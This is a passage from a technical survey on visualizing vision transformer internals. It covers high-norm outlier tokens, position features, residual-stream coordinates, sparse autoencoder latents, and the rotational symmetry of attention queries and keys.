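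### High-norm tokens

Image C in the worked example had one token with an enormous value. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) describes tokens in large ViTs that could produce such a value. In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch tokens leave the network with a norm (vector length) below 100, but 2.37% have a norm above 150. These outliers are roughly ten times as long as the other tokens. They first stand out around layer 15 of 40 and tend to appear on patches that closely resemble their neighbors, such as plain background.

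Darcet and colleagues found that outlier tokens hold less local information than normal ones. A linear model could recover a normal token's position in the image 41.7% of the time, compared with 22.8% for an outlier, and outliers were also worse for reconstructing the patch's pixels. But they were better for classifying the whole image. On an aircraft benchmark, a classifier given one normal token reached 17.1% accuracy, compared with 79.1% for one outlier and 87.3% for the class token. On ImageNet, the gap between normal and outlier tokens was only about three points. The researchers concluded that the model reuses uninformative patches to store global information. If the model is trained with a few extra tokens, called registers, which belong to no patch, the outliers disappear from the image.

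Not every model has outliers. Within DINOv2, Darcet and colleagues saw them only in the three largest sizes, but they also saw them in Base-size versions of two other models. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) found outliers in OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-S but not in DINOv2-B, confirming that small models can have them. Neither group tested the plain supervised ViT-B/16 used for most of the published neuron images, so we can't tell from this work whether outliers affect those images.

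The feed-forward layer reads a normalized copy of each token, which removes most of the difference in length, so a long token doesn't necessarily produce a large neuron value. Long tokens are a bigger problem for targets that read the residual stream directly, where a few coordinates can hold extremely large values at a few tokens. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found such values at patch positions that vary from image to image in CLIP and DINOv2, and always at the same register in a DINOv2 model with registers.

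But some feed-forward neurons do behave like image C, because they create the outliers. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) tracked token norms through OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 and found that the outliers appear right after the feed-forward block in layer 6. Fewer than ten neurons in that block had consistently high activations at outlier patches when averaged over 1,000 images, and the activation maps of three of them match the outlier positions almost perfectly.

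The researchers then showed that these "register neurons" cause the outliers. They took each neuron's highest value, copied it to a patch of their choice and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The outlier moved to the chosen patch. They could also arrange outliers in the shape of a heart. Setting the neurons to zero everywhere lowered the model's ImageNet accuracy by about 20%, so the model depends on having the outliers somewhere.

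Jiang and colleagues describe the role of these neurons as independent of the image. An optimized image for one of them might show flat, featureless regions, where outliers usually form, or an adversarial pattern. It would be a mistake to label either as a concept. Anyone who visualizes a whole layer will include a few of these neurons without knowing it, unless they check which neurons fire at high-norm tokens.

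Sparse autoencoder features divide in a similar way. Ro, Choi and Kim (*Beyond Semantics*, 2026) took two crops of the same photograph, one shifted by a single patch, and compared the patches that the crops share. Those patches contain identical pixels, yet in CLIP models the outliers often appeared in different places. They used the same shift to sort features by how much their maps move. In CLIP's ViT-B/16, the features whose maps move a lot had an average activation of 83.45 on outlier tokens and 1.66 on the others. If four of the 196 tokens were outliers, they would contribute slightly more than half of the summed activation for such features.

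Because of this instability, jitter probably moves the outliers to different places at each step, which would spread their influence over the whole image. For the same reason, a fixed list of tokens to ignore would be useless.

One recent result seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) trained separate autoencoders on registers and on high-norm tokens in DINOv2-small. The register features looked more like high-level concepts, while the high-norm features mostly described texture and background. Removing the five most active register features reduced the similarity between the original and altered representations by 48.17%, compared with 0.31% for high-norm features.

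There are two reasons not to read much into this. First, removing the five *least* active register features had almost the same effect, 47.05%, so the damage comes from disturbing the registers at all and is little evidence of what those features mean. Second, the researchers defined outliers as the top 2.37% of tokens by norm, a cutoff borrowed from the largest DINOv2 model. This cutoff selects some tokens even in a model with no true outliers, and both Darcet and colleagues and Baxevanakis and colleagues found none in the small DINOv2. The "texture" tokens may be ordinary patches with norms at the high end of the normal range.

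### Position and the edge of the image

Some features respond to a patch's position and hardly at all to its content. Fel and colleagues found features that fire only on the left or only along the bottom of the image, hundreds that fire only on registers, and one that fires only on the class token. Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026), in *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, examined ViT-B models that add a learned position vector to each patch, as ViT-B/16 does. Of the 3,840 autoencoder features they learned near the input, about 20 track position. Most of these cover a band of one or two rows or columns, and together the bands tile the grid. Shuffling these features between patches, without changing the image, lowered ImageNet accuracy by 24 to 31 points.

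Changing the image does little to activate a pure position feature, because the feature's value comes from the position vector, not the pixels. Ascent on one will probably produce noise even if the optimizer is working correctly. Position can also interfere with an ordinary neuron. If the position vector lowers the neuron's value on one side of the image, GELU switches it off there, the gradient vanishes, and the pattern grows only on the other side.

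Border patches are a special case in newer ViTs that use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on the row and column. This gives the model only relative positions, so it needs a fixed reference, and Mannes and colleagues found that it uses the edge of the image. Early in the network, a linear probe could read the row or column of a border patch with 95 to 100% accuracy, compared with 14 to 56% for interior patches. On a 14 by 14 grid, 52 of the 196 patches are on the border, so these unusual tokens make up more than a quarter of the terms in a sum over all patches. Ottlik's images often have black or white corners, which might be a related effect, but DeiT-S/16 uses learned position vectors and nobody has traced the cause.

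### Which tokens to leave out

For an ordinary feed-forward neuron before the last block, the sum or mean over patch tokens is a sensible default, and most of the legible images in the literature were made this way. The sum or mean should exclude the class token and any registers, because they don't describe a patch. The advice that follows is inferred from the studies above, none of which tested whether leaving tokens out improves an optimized image.

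In a model with high-norm tokens, the objective can skip any patch token whose norm exceeds a cutoff. The cutoff has to be chosen from that model's own distribution of norms. Darcet and colleagues used 150 for DINOv2, Jiang and colleagues used 75 for OpenCLIP, and Ro and colleagues used 60 for CLIP's ViT-B/16. Because outliers move when the image shifts, the program needs to find them again for every jittered copy at every step. If a version of the model with registers exists, using it is simpler. Jiang and colleagues also add a register to an already trained model by appending a blank token and moving the register neurons' activity there.

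This advice may not carry over to models such as Swin, which restricts attention to local windows. Baxevanakis and colleagues found that Swin's high-norm tokens gather on meaningful regions and preserve pixel detail slightly better than its other tokens. Skipping them could therefore remove the content that a visualization is meant to show.

Dropping the outer ring of patches from the objective leaves 144 tokens and is worth trying when the corners or edges of an image look strange. The outer 16 pixels on each side would receive gradient only through attention from the inner tokens, so they would mean little.

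In any of these cases, a quick check is to run the finished image through the network once more and plot the neuron's value at each token. If four tokens supply most of the total, the image is closer to C than to A, and those tokens' positions and norms are worth checking before naming the neuron. Repeating the ascent at two or three single interior patches, as Ottlik did, then shows whether the all-patch image is a fair summary of that neuron.

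## Can the residual stream be visualized?

The residual stream is a natural target to try after the feed-forward neurons, because every attention and feed-forward layer adds its result to it. In ViT-B/16 it holds 768 numbers per token. The simplest target is one of these coordinates, summed over the tokens:

$$a(x) = \sum_p z_{p,i}(x).$$

A feed-forward neuron's activation after GELU can't go far below zero, but a coordinate of the residual stream can be strongly negative. Each coordinate therefore has two images, one from maximizing it and one from minimizing it. There is no architectural reason to consider the image from maximizing more meaningful.

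### Single coordinates

The three published sets of images of single coordinates seem to conflict. Ghiasi and colleagues list the inputs to the attention layers among their failures. They found the images roughly meaningful in early layers and hard to interpret in deeper ones. They explain this by saying that the model packs more than 768 features into 768 coordinates, and that early layers have fewer features to store. The other two sets of images look more successful.

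| Source | Model | Site | Constraints on the image | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghiasi and colleagues | Mostly ViT-B/16 | Input to attention | Total variation, jitter, ColorShift, shrinking noise | Roughly meaningful early, entangled late |
| Zhu and Cangelosi | ViT-B/16 | Hidden states of layers 1 to 5 | Fourier parametrization, random transformations | Fine textures, then larger structures |
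| *Transformer and Mixer Features* | ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/16 | Feed-forward output or block output | Gaussian blur, jitter | Patterns that grow more complex with depth |

The results for the early layers hardly conflict. Zhu and Cangelosi ran 1,000 steps per image and got dots, lines and stripes in layers 1 and 2, larger groupings in layers 3 and 4, and complex patterns across the whole image in layer 5. This is compatible with "roughly meaningful". They show images from deep layers of two convolutional networks, but no ViT images from layers 6 to 12. They also comment that understandable images are harder to produce for large models such as ViT-B/16, particularly in deeper layers, which fits the earlier failures.

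These two studies may have visualized nearly the same site. A "hidden state" usually means the stream leaving a block, which is also the vector that enters the next block. But Ghiasi and colleagues don't specify whether they measured the attention input before or after layer normalization, which affects the ascent. Before normalization, a coordinate can grow just because the whole token vector gets longer. After normalization, the 768 numbers have a mean of zero and a mean square of one, so no coordinate can exceed $\sqrt{767}$, or about 27.7, leaving aside the learned scale and shift. The ascent then has to raise the coordinate relative to the others.

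The deep images in *Transformer and Mixer Features* are the only real challenge to the claim that deep coordinates fail. However, the page describes its target both as the output of the feed-forward layer and as the output of the block. The feed-forward output is only what one layer adds to a coordinate, while the block output also includes everything that earlier layers added. If the images show the feed-forward output, they don't contradict the failures. The models also differ, and ViT-L/16 has 1,024 coordinates to spread its features over, though a larger model may also have more features to store.

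The image constraints probably explain less. Ghiasi and colleagues got legible images from deep feed-forward neurons using the same recipe that failed on the deep residual stream, so their optimizer was not too weak in general. A Fourier parametrization might still help with some targets more than others.

The standard for success matters more, because an image can have a clear structure without revealing what the coordinate responds to. Ghiasi and colleagues put each failed image beside the ImageNet photograph that activates the coordinate most, which makes a mismatch easy to see. Zhu and Cangelosi describe only the synthetic images, and some of the structure in those images may come from the patch grid. When they used a similar method to make adversarial examples, the changes to the ViT's images formed a grid or checkerboard that was weaker or absent for a ResNet. The same effect could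 partly explain the regular dots and stripes in layers 1 and 2.

The gradient is another possible source of noise. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* used gradients to find small sets of units that account for a ViT's predictions. When the researchers removed certain noisy paths through attention and normalization from the gradient, the score for how well sets of raw coordinates reproduced the predictions rose from 26.3% to 61.4%. This suggests that ordinary gradients are a poor guide to which coordinates matter. The same correction might not clean up an optimized image, because the corrected gradient no longer points in the direction of steepest ascent.

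### Why neighboring layers look alike

Ghiasi and colleagues noticed that images for the same coordinate in different layers can resemble each other. Skip connections explain this. Writing $z^{(\ell)}$ for the stream leaving block $\ell$ and $\Delta^{(\ell+1)}$ for everything the next block adds,

$$z^{(\ell+1)}_{p,i} = z^{(\ell)}_{p,i} + \Delta^{(\ell+1)}_{p,i},$$

and the gradient with respect to the image splits into the same two parts. The stream leaving block 6 contains all 11 terms of the stream leaving block 5, plus two new ones. Unless the new terms dominate, the pixel changes that raise the coordinate after block 5 also raise it after block 6.

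A row of similar images for coordinate 300 is therefore weak evidence that several layers independently detect the same thing. Feed-forward neurons don't have this problem, because neurons with the same index in different blocks are unrelated. To find what a particular block contributes to a coordinate, one should maximize $\Delta$, or just the part of it that comes from attention or from the feed-forward layer.

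Directions that combine many coordinates also persist across layers. The residual replacement study used directions learned by sparse autoencoders to trace how a ViT-B/16 recognized a Granny Smith apple. Directions for green dominated layers 0 to 5. Directions for round shapes appeared by layer 6 and for round fruits by layer 8. A direction specific to Granny Smiths appeared in layer 9 and remained until the end. For every direction in this chain, the most similar direction in the next layer was also part of the chain. Images for these directions should therefore also form groups of near-duplicates.

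One direction in layer 4 seems to combine two directions from layer 3 rather than copy one forward. It had cosine similarities of 0.44 and 0.48 with the two directions, but 0.62 with their sum. The image for the layer-4 direction could therefore differ from the images for both layer-3 directions.

### Choosing a direction

The 768 axes of the stream may be arbitrary, for reasons that a later section covers. If they are, a feature could lie along any direction $w$, and the target becomes

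$$a_w(x) = \sum_p w \cdot z_p(x), \qquad \frac{\partial a_w}{\partial x} = \sum_i w_i \sum_p \frac{\partial z_{p,i}}{\partial x}.$$

The gradient for a direction is a weighted sum of the gradients for the coordinates, so optimizing an image for a direction takes the same amount of compute as optimizing one for a single coordinate. Scaling $w$ to length one helps because doubling its length would double the activation but leave the image penalty unchanged, which has the same effect as halving the penalty's weight.

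The difficulty is finding a good $w$. A sparse autoencoder learns many candidates without labels, and it actually supplies two directions for each latent. Let $h$ be a token's vector. The encoder computes

$$u_k = e_k \cdot h + c_k,$$

where $c_k$ is a constant, and usually sets most of the results to zero. The decoder then rebuilds $h$ by adding up decoder directions $d_k$, each multiplied by its latent's value. So $e_k$ measures the feature and $d_k$ is the feature's contribution to the stream.

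These two directions can give different images. Suppose the stream had only two dimensions, with two features stored along

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \qquad d_2 = (0.6, 0.8).$$

An image containing only feature 2 gives $h = (0.6, 0.8)$. The dot product of $h$ with $d_1$ is 0.6 even though feature 1 is absent, so an ascent along $d_1$ could succeed partly by adding feature 2 to the image. The encoder direction $e_1 = (1, -0.75)$ avoids this because its dot product is 1 with feature 1 and 0 with feature 2. But $e_1$ equals about $1.56\,d_1 - 0.94\,d_2$, so pushing the token's vector along it means adding a negative amount of feature 2, which may never happen in a photograph. The encoder direction is the more faithful choice for showing what activates a latent, as long as some image prior keeps the ascent near realistic inputs.

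With thousands of features in 768 dimensions, the encoder can't cancel every overlap. Most autoencoders therefore add a rule that removes small values.

### Thresholds and missing gradients

These rules make the latents cleaner but gradient ascent harder. In the table, $u$ is the latent's value at one token before the rule is applied.

| Rule | Value after the rule | Where the gradient is zero |
|---|---|---|
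| None (linear encoder) | $u$ | Nowhere, in general |
| JumpReLU | $u$ if it exceeds a learned threshold $\tau$, otherwise 0 | Tokens where $u$ is below $\tau$ |
| ReLU top-k | $u$ if it is positive and among the $k$ largest latents at that token, otherwise 0 | Tokens where $u$ is negative or too many latents are larger |
| Absolute top-k | $u$ if its size is among the $k$ largest at that token, otherwise 0 | Tokens where too many latents are larger in size |

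The last three follow the definitions in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, 2026), which describes sparse networks trained to replace the feed-forward layers of CLIP models. These networks compute their latents from the normalized input to the feed-forward layer, but the same rules apply to autoencoders on the residual stream.

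At tokens where a latent passes the rule, its gradient is the same as for a linear encoder, and the other tokens contribute nothing to the gradient. Chatzoudis and colleagues kept 128 of 12,288 latents per token, or about 1%, so the average latent would be active on about two of the 196 patches in a photograph. A random starting image may not activate the chosen latent on any patch. The gradient of the activation is then exactly zero, and only the image penalty changes the pixels.

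A JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 2 is 0 at $u = 1.9$ and 2.1 at $u = 2.1$. Crossing the threshold produces a large gain, but the gradient just below it is zero, so it doesn't direct the ascent toward the threshold. Training methods work around this with an approximate gradient for the threshold, but that doesn't help with ordinary backpropagation through the trained encoder.

Under a top-k rule, whether a latent stays active also depends on the scores of the other latents. Suppose the chosen latent's score $u$ is 4, the smallest of the $k$ that are kept, and the largest excluded latent is at 3.9. An update might raise the chosen latent to 4.1 and the excluded one to 4.2. The chosen latent then drops to zero, even though its own score rose. The gradient doesn't include the other latents, so it doesn't account for this. Such drops could make the ascent unstable, especially when jitter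 changes the ranking at every step.

The absolute version also keeps strongly negative latents, which lower the sum. The ascent raises such a latent toward zero until other latents exceed it in size and the rule removes it. This improves the objective without making the feature appear.

The simplest remedy is to maximize $u$ and apply the full rule only to the finished image, to check that the latent is active. But tokens that stay inactive can still raise the total, as they can when maximizing a neuron before GELU. Another option is to start from a photograph that already activates the latent, but the result will then depend on that photograph.

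### What SALVE visualizes

*SALVE* applies activation maximization to latents directly. For latent $l$ with value $\phi_l(x)$, it maximizes

$$\phi_l(x) - \lambda_{2}\lVert x\rVert_2^2 - \lambda_{\mathrm{TV}}\,\mathrm{TV}(x).$$

The first penalty discourages large pixel values. At every step, the method also pads the image, shifts it by up to 8 pixels, rescales and rotates it slightly, and crops it back to 224 by 224.

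*SALVE* applies its framework to a ResNet-18 and a ViT-B/16, both fine-tuned on Imagenette, a ten-class dataset. But the only optimized image comes from the ResNet. It starts as noise, develops circles and ends with the dimpled texture of golf balls. For the ViT, the paper instead shows heatmaps over photographs, which highlight a church and an English springer spaniel. So the paper doesn't demonstrate that activation maximization works on a vision transformer's latents.

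Even if the paper had included ViT images, they would cover a narrow case. The autoencoder was trained only on the class token after the last block, so its latents don't represent patch tokens or earlier layers. With ten classes, most of the strongest latents each correspond closely to one class, so their images might look much like those made for the class logits.

The encoder is linear and has no threshold, so it avoids the missing gradients described above. Maximizing a latent is therefore the same as maximizing a fixed direction in the class token. The sparsity penalty used in training helps determine that direction but doesn't affect the gradient ascent.

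A linear latent can be negative, so the researcher needs to check its sign. *SALVE* ranks the latents for each class by the absolute value of their average. If a latent's average for "church" is strongly negative, maximizing it should move the image away from churches, and the researcher should minimize it instead.

The numbering of the latents isn't stable either. Ten ResNet autoencoders trained from different random starts each learned a different set of latents, although suppressing the main latent for a class affected predictions in nearly the same way each time. An image labeled "latent 12" is therefore meaningful only with reference to the autoencoder it came from.

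### Photographs and patches instead

The residual replacement study is a much broader test of directions in the stream, but it doesn't use synthetic images. The researchers trained top-k autoencoders on the stream at each layer of a supervised ViT-B/16, CLIP and DINOv2, and people labeled 6,600 latents. The early latents that activate on only a patch or two became consistently interpretable when the researchers showed those patches instead of whole photographs.

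One latent in layer 0 detects L-shaped corners, but only when they line up with the patch grid and aren't split across several patches. Activation maximization usually applies random jitter to suppress noise, which could prevent such a corner from forming. With 16-pixel patches, there are 256 possible offsets between a pattern and the grid, and only one keeps the original alignment. Shifting the image by whole patches would preserve the alignment but might leave more grid artifacts.

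The study avoided activation maximization because, according to a footnote, earlier work had found the method less effective than top-activating photographs and its images less interpretable in ViTs. One of the two papers cited for this, by Borowski and others, is about convolutional networks, as its title shows. The footnote is therefore a reasonable argument for showing photographs, but weak evidence about how well activation maximization would work on ViT latents.

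To study curve latents, the researchers used a third kind of image, synthetic curves drawn at many angles, and measured how strongly each latent responded. Each curve latent in the second layer responded most strongly to a particular angle, and together the latents covered the full range of angles. This method works only when someone already suspects what a latent detects, but it is more precise than a single optimized image.

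The researchers also compared latents with raw neurons, which here appear to be single coordinates of the stream. For each layer, they sampled 640 visualizations of latents and neurons and rated each as interpretable, maybe interpretable or not interpretable, without knowing which type it showed. Sixteen students with no background in the field rated visualizations in the same way. Both the researchers and the students found the latents more interpretable at every layer.

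The raters looked at photographs and patches, so neither noisy gradients nor a poor image prior can explain why the raw coordinates did worse. The coordinates themselves must therefore be at least part of the reason the images from Ghiasi and colleagues failed. Autoencoders for deeper layers generally needed more latents, or more of them active at once, to reconstruct the stream equally well, though the last two layers needed fewer. This general trend fits the idea that deeper layers store more features.

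The paper also states that ViT neurons are more polysemantic than those of convolutional networks. It cites three works for this claim but doesn't measure it. Two of them, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* and *Toy Models of Superposition*, don't compare the two kinds of vision model. The study's ratings compare latents with coordinates inside transformers, so they can't show whether convolutional neurons are less polysemantic.

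The labels have some predictive value. For each of seven ImageNet classes known for misleading cues, the researchers removed one latent that seemed to represent the cue, such as graffiti for "freight car". The model got better at telling images of the real object from images with only the cue. Its score on this task rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect, and its overall accuracy barely changed. A label suggested by an optimized image could be tested in the same way.

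### How interpretable are the latents?

A latent can be more interpretable than a raw coordinate and still be hard to interpret. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested how well a language model could describe vision latents. They divided each photograph into a 4 by 4 grid and had another model caption every square. Given the captions and a latent's activations for five photographs, the language model guessed what the latent detects, then used that guess to predict the latent's activations on ten other photographs. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

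The researchers tried three kinds of autoencoder on three vision models and three datasets. Average scores across the 27 combinations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Yet the autoencoders reconstructed the original activations well, explaining 89% to 99% of the variance, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the latents make sense to people. Other common measures of quality mostly did not agree with this score or with each other.

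Top-k autoencoders did worst, with average scores from 0.02 to 0.16. This seems to conflict with the residual replacement study, which also used top-k autoencoders, but a latent can be easier to interpret than a coordinate and still be hard to describe. A difference in how many latents were active at once may also help explain the discrepancy. About 20% were active in the top-k autoencoders that Chiaburu and colleagues tested, compared with 1% in the CLIP networks described above.

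The scores probably understate what some latents represent. Each captioned square is 56 pixels wide, so the caption may miss a corner or an edge that fills one 16-pixel patch. Captions also leave out visual details that are hard to put into words. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that errors by the captioning and language models could lower the scores. When they checked against human judgment, they found a correlation of 0.62, but they used only two latents and 14 images, and the confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87.

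Optimized images don't depend on captions, so they might help with these latents. But neither *SALVE* nor the residual replacement study compares optimized images of latents with those of feed-forward neurons, so the evidence that latents are good targets comes mainly from photographs.

A fair comparison would use one network and one recipe, and would choose latents, raw coordinates and feed-forward neurons at random from every block. It would also need to put the targets on a common scale, for example by dividing each one by its standard deviation over a set of photographs, so that the image penalty has the same relative weight for each target. People could then rate the images without knowing which kind of unit produced them, as the 16 students did with photographs.

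## Can queries, keys, values and attention heads be visualized?

Before settling on feed-forward neurons, Ghiasi and colleagues tried visualizing the attention layer, with poor results. Single coordinates of the queries, keys and values produced high-frequency patterns that look adversarial, and those from deep layers are no easier to interpret than those from early ones. The patterns show none of the clear progression from textures to objects seen in feed-forward neurons.

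They attribute this to crowding, as they do for the residual stream, because the queries, keys and values each have only 768 numbers per token across all 12 heads. But the input to the attention layer is just as wide, and its images were roughly meaningful in early layers, so width alone can't explain why the images for queries computed from that input are worse. However, this comparison rests on a few examples judged by eye.

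Keys contain useful information, so a lack of it isn't the problem either. *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers* (Pan, Philip and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work on segmentation (dividing an image into objects) that got its best results from key vectors. That work used each key as a whole vector, so the problem may be picking out one coordinate.

### Why a single coordinate is arbitrary

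Let $h_i$ be the normalized vector of token $i$, written as a row of 768 numbers. One head computes the query $q_i = h_i W_Q$ and the key $k_j = h_j W_K$, where both matrices are 768 by 64. The score between the two tokens, before the softmax, is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i k_j^\top}{8} = \frac{h_i\, W_Q W_K^\top\, h_j^\top}{8}.$$

The two matrices matter only through their product. Take any invertible 64 by 64 matrix $M$, and replace $W_Q$ with $W_Q M$ and $W_K$ with $W_K M^{-\top}$, the inverse transpose. Then

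$$(W_Q M)(W_K M^{-\top})^\top = W_Q M M^{-1} W_K^\top = W_Q W_K^\top.$$

Every score stays the same, so the network gives the same output for every image. But each query has changed from $q_i$ to $q_i M$, and its first coordinate is now a mixture of the old coordinates. Any bias vectors change in the same way as the matrices.

The same thing happens with the values. Replace $W_V$ with $W_V M$ and the head's part of the output matrix, $W_O$, with $M^{-1} W_O$. With attention weights $A_{ij}$ and values $v_j$, the head adds

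$$\Big(\sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j M\Big) M^{-1} W_O = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j W_O$$

to the residual stream, exactly as before. So the coordinates of a value are arbitrary, and so are those of the head's output before the output matrix. What the head finally adds to the stream is not. Each head of ViT-B/16 has 4,096 free numbers in the $M$ for its queries and keys, and another 4,096 in the $M$ for its values.

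A two-dimensional example makes this concrete. Suppose the first coordinate of a head's queries and keys measures stripes and the second measures redness. A patch with the query $(3, 1)$ and a patch with the key $(2, 0)$ have a dot product of 6. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees, with

$$M = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The inverse transpose of a rotation $M$ is $M$ itself, so the keys rotate the same way as the queries. The query becomes about $(2.83, -1.41)$ and the key about $(1.41, -1.41)$. Their dot product is still $4 + 2 = 6$. But maximizing the first query coordinate now requires stripes and redness together, and maximizing the second requires redness without stripes. Two networks that behave identically would therefore give different images for "query coordinate 1".

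Feed-forward neurons can't be rotated this way without changing the layer's output, because GELU acts on each neuron separately. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) makes the same distinction between feed-forward layers, which allow their hidden units to be reordered, and attention layers, which allow rotations.

If $M = -I$, every query and key changes sign, so the images from maximizing and minimizing a coordinate are swapped. $M$ can also rescale a head, multiplying its queries by 10 and dividing its keys by 10. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) uses this kind of rescaling to show that ranking heads by gradient size can give different rankings for networks that compute the same function. In activation maximization, the rescaling would make a fixed total variation penalty ten times weaker relative to a query coordinate and ten times stronger relative to a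 key coordinate. The query image might come out noisy and the key image blurred, and neither effect would reflect what the head detects.

This may not fully explain the failure. The derivation shows that the architecture favors no particular axes, but training could still have produced useful ones. It also predicts blended images rather than noise, since an image can show both stripes and redness. Perhaps no natural image shows a blend of dozens of features, so the ascent produces adversarial patterns instead. An easy test would be to draw a random $M$, make images for the new coordinates, and ask people whether they are any harder to interpret than images for the original ones. If they aren't, the original axes are no better than random.

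### Rotary position encoding

Many newer ViTs use rotary position encoding, which rotates the 64 coordinates of a query or key in 32 separate pairs, each at its own rate. This restricts $M$, which must give the same result whether it acts before or after these rotations. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) derives that $M$ can rotate and rescale each pair, but can't mix different pairs unless they turn at the same rate. This leaves 64 free numbers per head instead of 4,096. *GaugeQuant* (2026), a method for compressing language models, doesn't use the remaining query-key rotations because there are too few to help.

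The values can still be written in any basis, because the position rotations apply only to queries and keys. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) confirms this and proves that rotary attention has no other symmetries of this kind.

So a single query coordinate is still arbitrary in a rotary model, but the length of the query within one pair of coordinates, $\sqrt{q_1^2 + q_2^2}$, changes only in scale under any allowed $M$ and could serve as a target. ViT-B/16 instead adds learned position vectors at the input, so its $M$ is unrestricted.

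### The score between two patches

One way around the problem is to maximize a quantity that $M$ leaves alone. The most direct choice is the score itself, for one head, one query patch $i$ and one key patch $j$:

$$a(x) = s_{ij}(x).$$

Ottlik optimized images for this target in DeiT-S/16 and called the outcome "weird results". In the examples from layers 2, 3 and 4, it was hard to tell which part of the image belonged to the query and which to the key.

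Images were more orderly when the query and the key came from the same patch. For two heads in layer 2, Ottlik seemed to get one consistent pattern when the query and key patches were the same or close together, and another when they were apart. Ottlik also optimized across all patches at once, with each patch paired with itself. This gave the same pattern as a single patch for one head in layer 1 but not for another, so the all-patch image isn't a reliable summary here.

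Part of the difficulty is that the target is a product. Its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial s_{ij}}{\partial x} = \frac{1}{8}\left(\frac{\partial q_i}{\partial x}\, k_j^\top + \frac{\partial k_j}{\partial x}\, q_i^\top\right),$$

so the direction in which the query moves depends on the current key, and the other way round. Both start out as whatever random noise happens to produce. If the query and key are both slightly positive along some direction, the ascent makes them more positive. If both are slightly negative, it makes them more negative, and the score rises just the same. Different starting images can therefore lead to quite different results for the same pair of patches.

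A sensible fix, which Ottlik lists as a next step, is to hold the query patch constant and optimize only the key patch. The query could come from a photograph, for example from a patch on a dog's ear. With $q_i$ constant, the score is a linear target at one patch, and the optimized image should show what would draw attention from the ear patch.

The softmax causes a different problem, because a high score produces a high attention weight only if the other scores in the same row are lower. The table shows one query with 197 keys, where the chosen patch has a score of 8 in every case.

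| Score of the class token | Score of each of the other 195 patches | Attention weight on the chosen patch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 93.8% |
| 10 | 0 | 11.8% |
| 0 | 8 | 0.5% |

The second row resembles what Ottlik saw. In the early layers of DeiT-S/16, the class token seemed to get a high weight by default, and some heads attended only to it for most inputs. Even after optimization, the chosen key often scored lower than the class token or a patch close to the query. Such an image shows what raises the score, but the head would hardly use the chosen patch when processing that image. The last row describes what happens when the optimization fills the image with copies of one pattern.

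The raw score also contains a part that has no effect on the network. Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *AttentionViz* that adding one constant vector to all of a head's keys leaves its attention unchanged, because this shifts every score in a row by the same amount and the softmax cancels the shift. An ascent on $s_{ij}$ can therefore raise the score by aligning the query with what all the keys share, without moving any attention to patch $j$. In some heads, Yeh and colleagues found that the queries and keys formed separate clusters until they shifted the keys, which suggests that the shared part can be large.

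Subtracting another score from the same row removes this part. If the class token is the main rival, a natural objective is

$$a(x) = s_{ij}(x) - s_{i,\mathrm{cls}}(x).$$

Maximizing the logarithm of the attention weight would account for all the other scores at once. However, like a class probability, the weight can also rise because those scores fall, and the image may then mostly show what lowers them.

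### Pairs of directions

A score mixes everything that a head compares. Pan and colleagues separate it into parts with a singular value decomposition, which writes the query-key product as a sum of simple terms:

$$W_Q W_K^\top = \sum_{n=1}^{64} \sigma_n\, u_n v_n^\top, \qquad 8\, s_{ij} = \sum_{n=1}^{64} \sigma_n\, (h_i u_n)(h_j v_n).$$

Each term, or mode, has a query direction $u_n$, a key direction $v_n$ and a strength $\sigma_n$. A token whose vector points along $u_n$ attends to tokens whose vectors point along $v_n$. The decomposition depends only on the product, so changing $M$ does not affect it. Only the signs are arbitrary, because flipping both $u_n$ and $v_n$ leaves the term unchanged. Each direction therefore has two images worth making.

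Either direction could be a target by itself, summed over the patches like any other direction in the residual stream. To show the interaction, one could maximize

$$a(x) = \max_p\,(h_p u_n)\;\cdot\;\max_p\,(h_p v_n),$$

which rewards an image that has the query feature in one place and the key feature in another. The preprint of *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2024) ranks ImageNet photographs by this product. It shows the top eight photographs for each mode, with the query side in red and the key side in cyan, and doesn't optimize any images.

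The photographs suggest that some modes would be good targets. In a ViT-B/16 trained without labels using DINO, one mode in layer 6 links an animal's face to its eyes, nose and mouth. One in layer 7 links the lower part of a car to the upper part and the wheels, and one in layer 8 links a fish to the person holding it. Modes in early layers usually represent colors or textures, and sometimes positions.

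In many of the 16 models Pan and colleagues studied, the two directions of a mode tend to be similar in early layers and less similar later, though in DINO, DeiT and some others the similarity rises again in the last few layers. This similarity affects what an image for a single patch can show. If $u_n = v_n$, the mode contributes $\sigma_n (h_i u_n)^2$ to the score of a patch with itself, which is large when the patch strongly contains either a feature or its opposite. If $v_n = -u_n$, the contribution is never positive. Ottlik's same-patch images therefore favor modes whose two directions agree, and could miss interactions like the one between faces and eyes.

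A direction can be independent of $M$ and still not be meaningful. The decomposition forces the query directions in a head to be perpendicular to each other, and the key directions too, but the features a network learns may overlap. It also uses only the weights, so a mode with a large $\sigma_n$ may hardly vary between real images.

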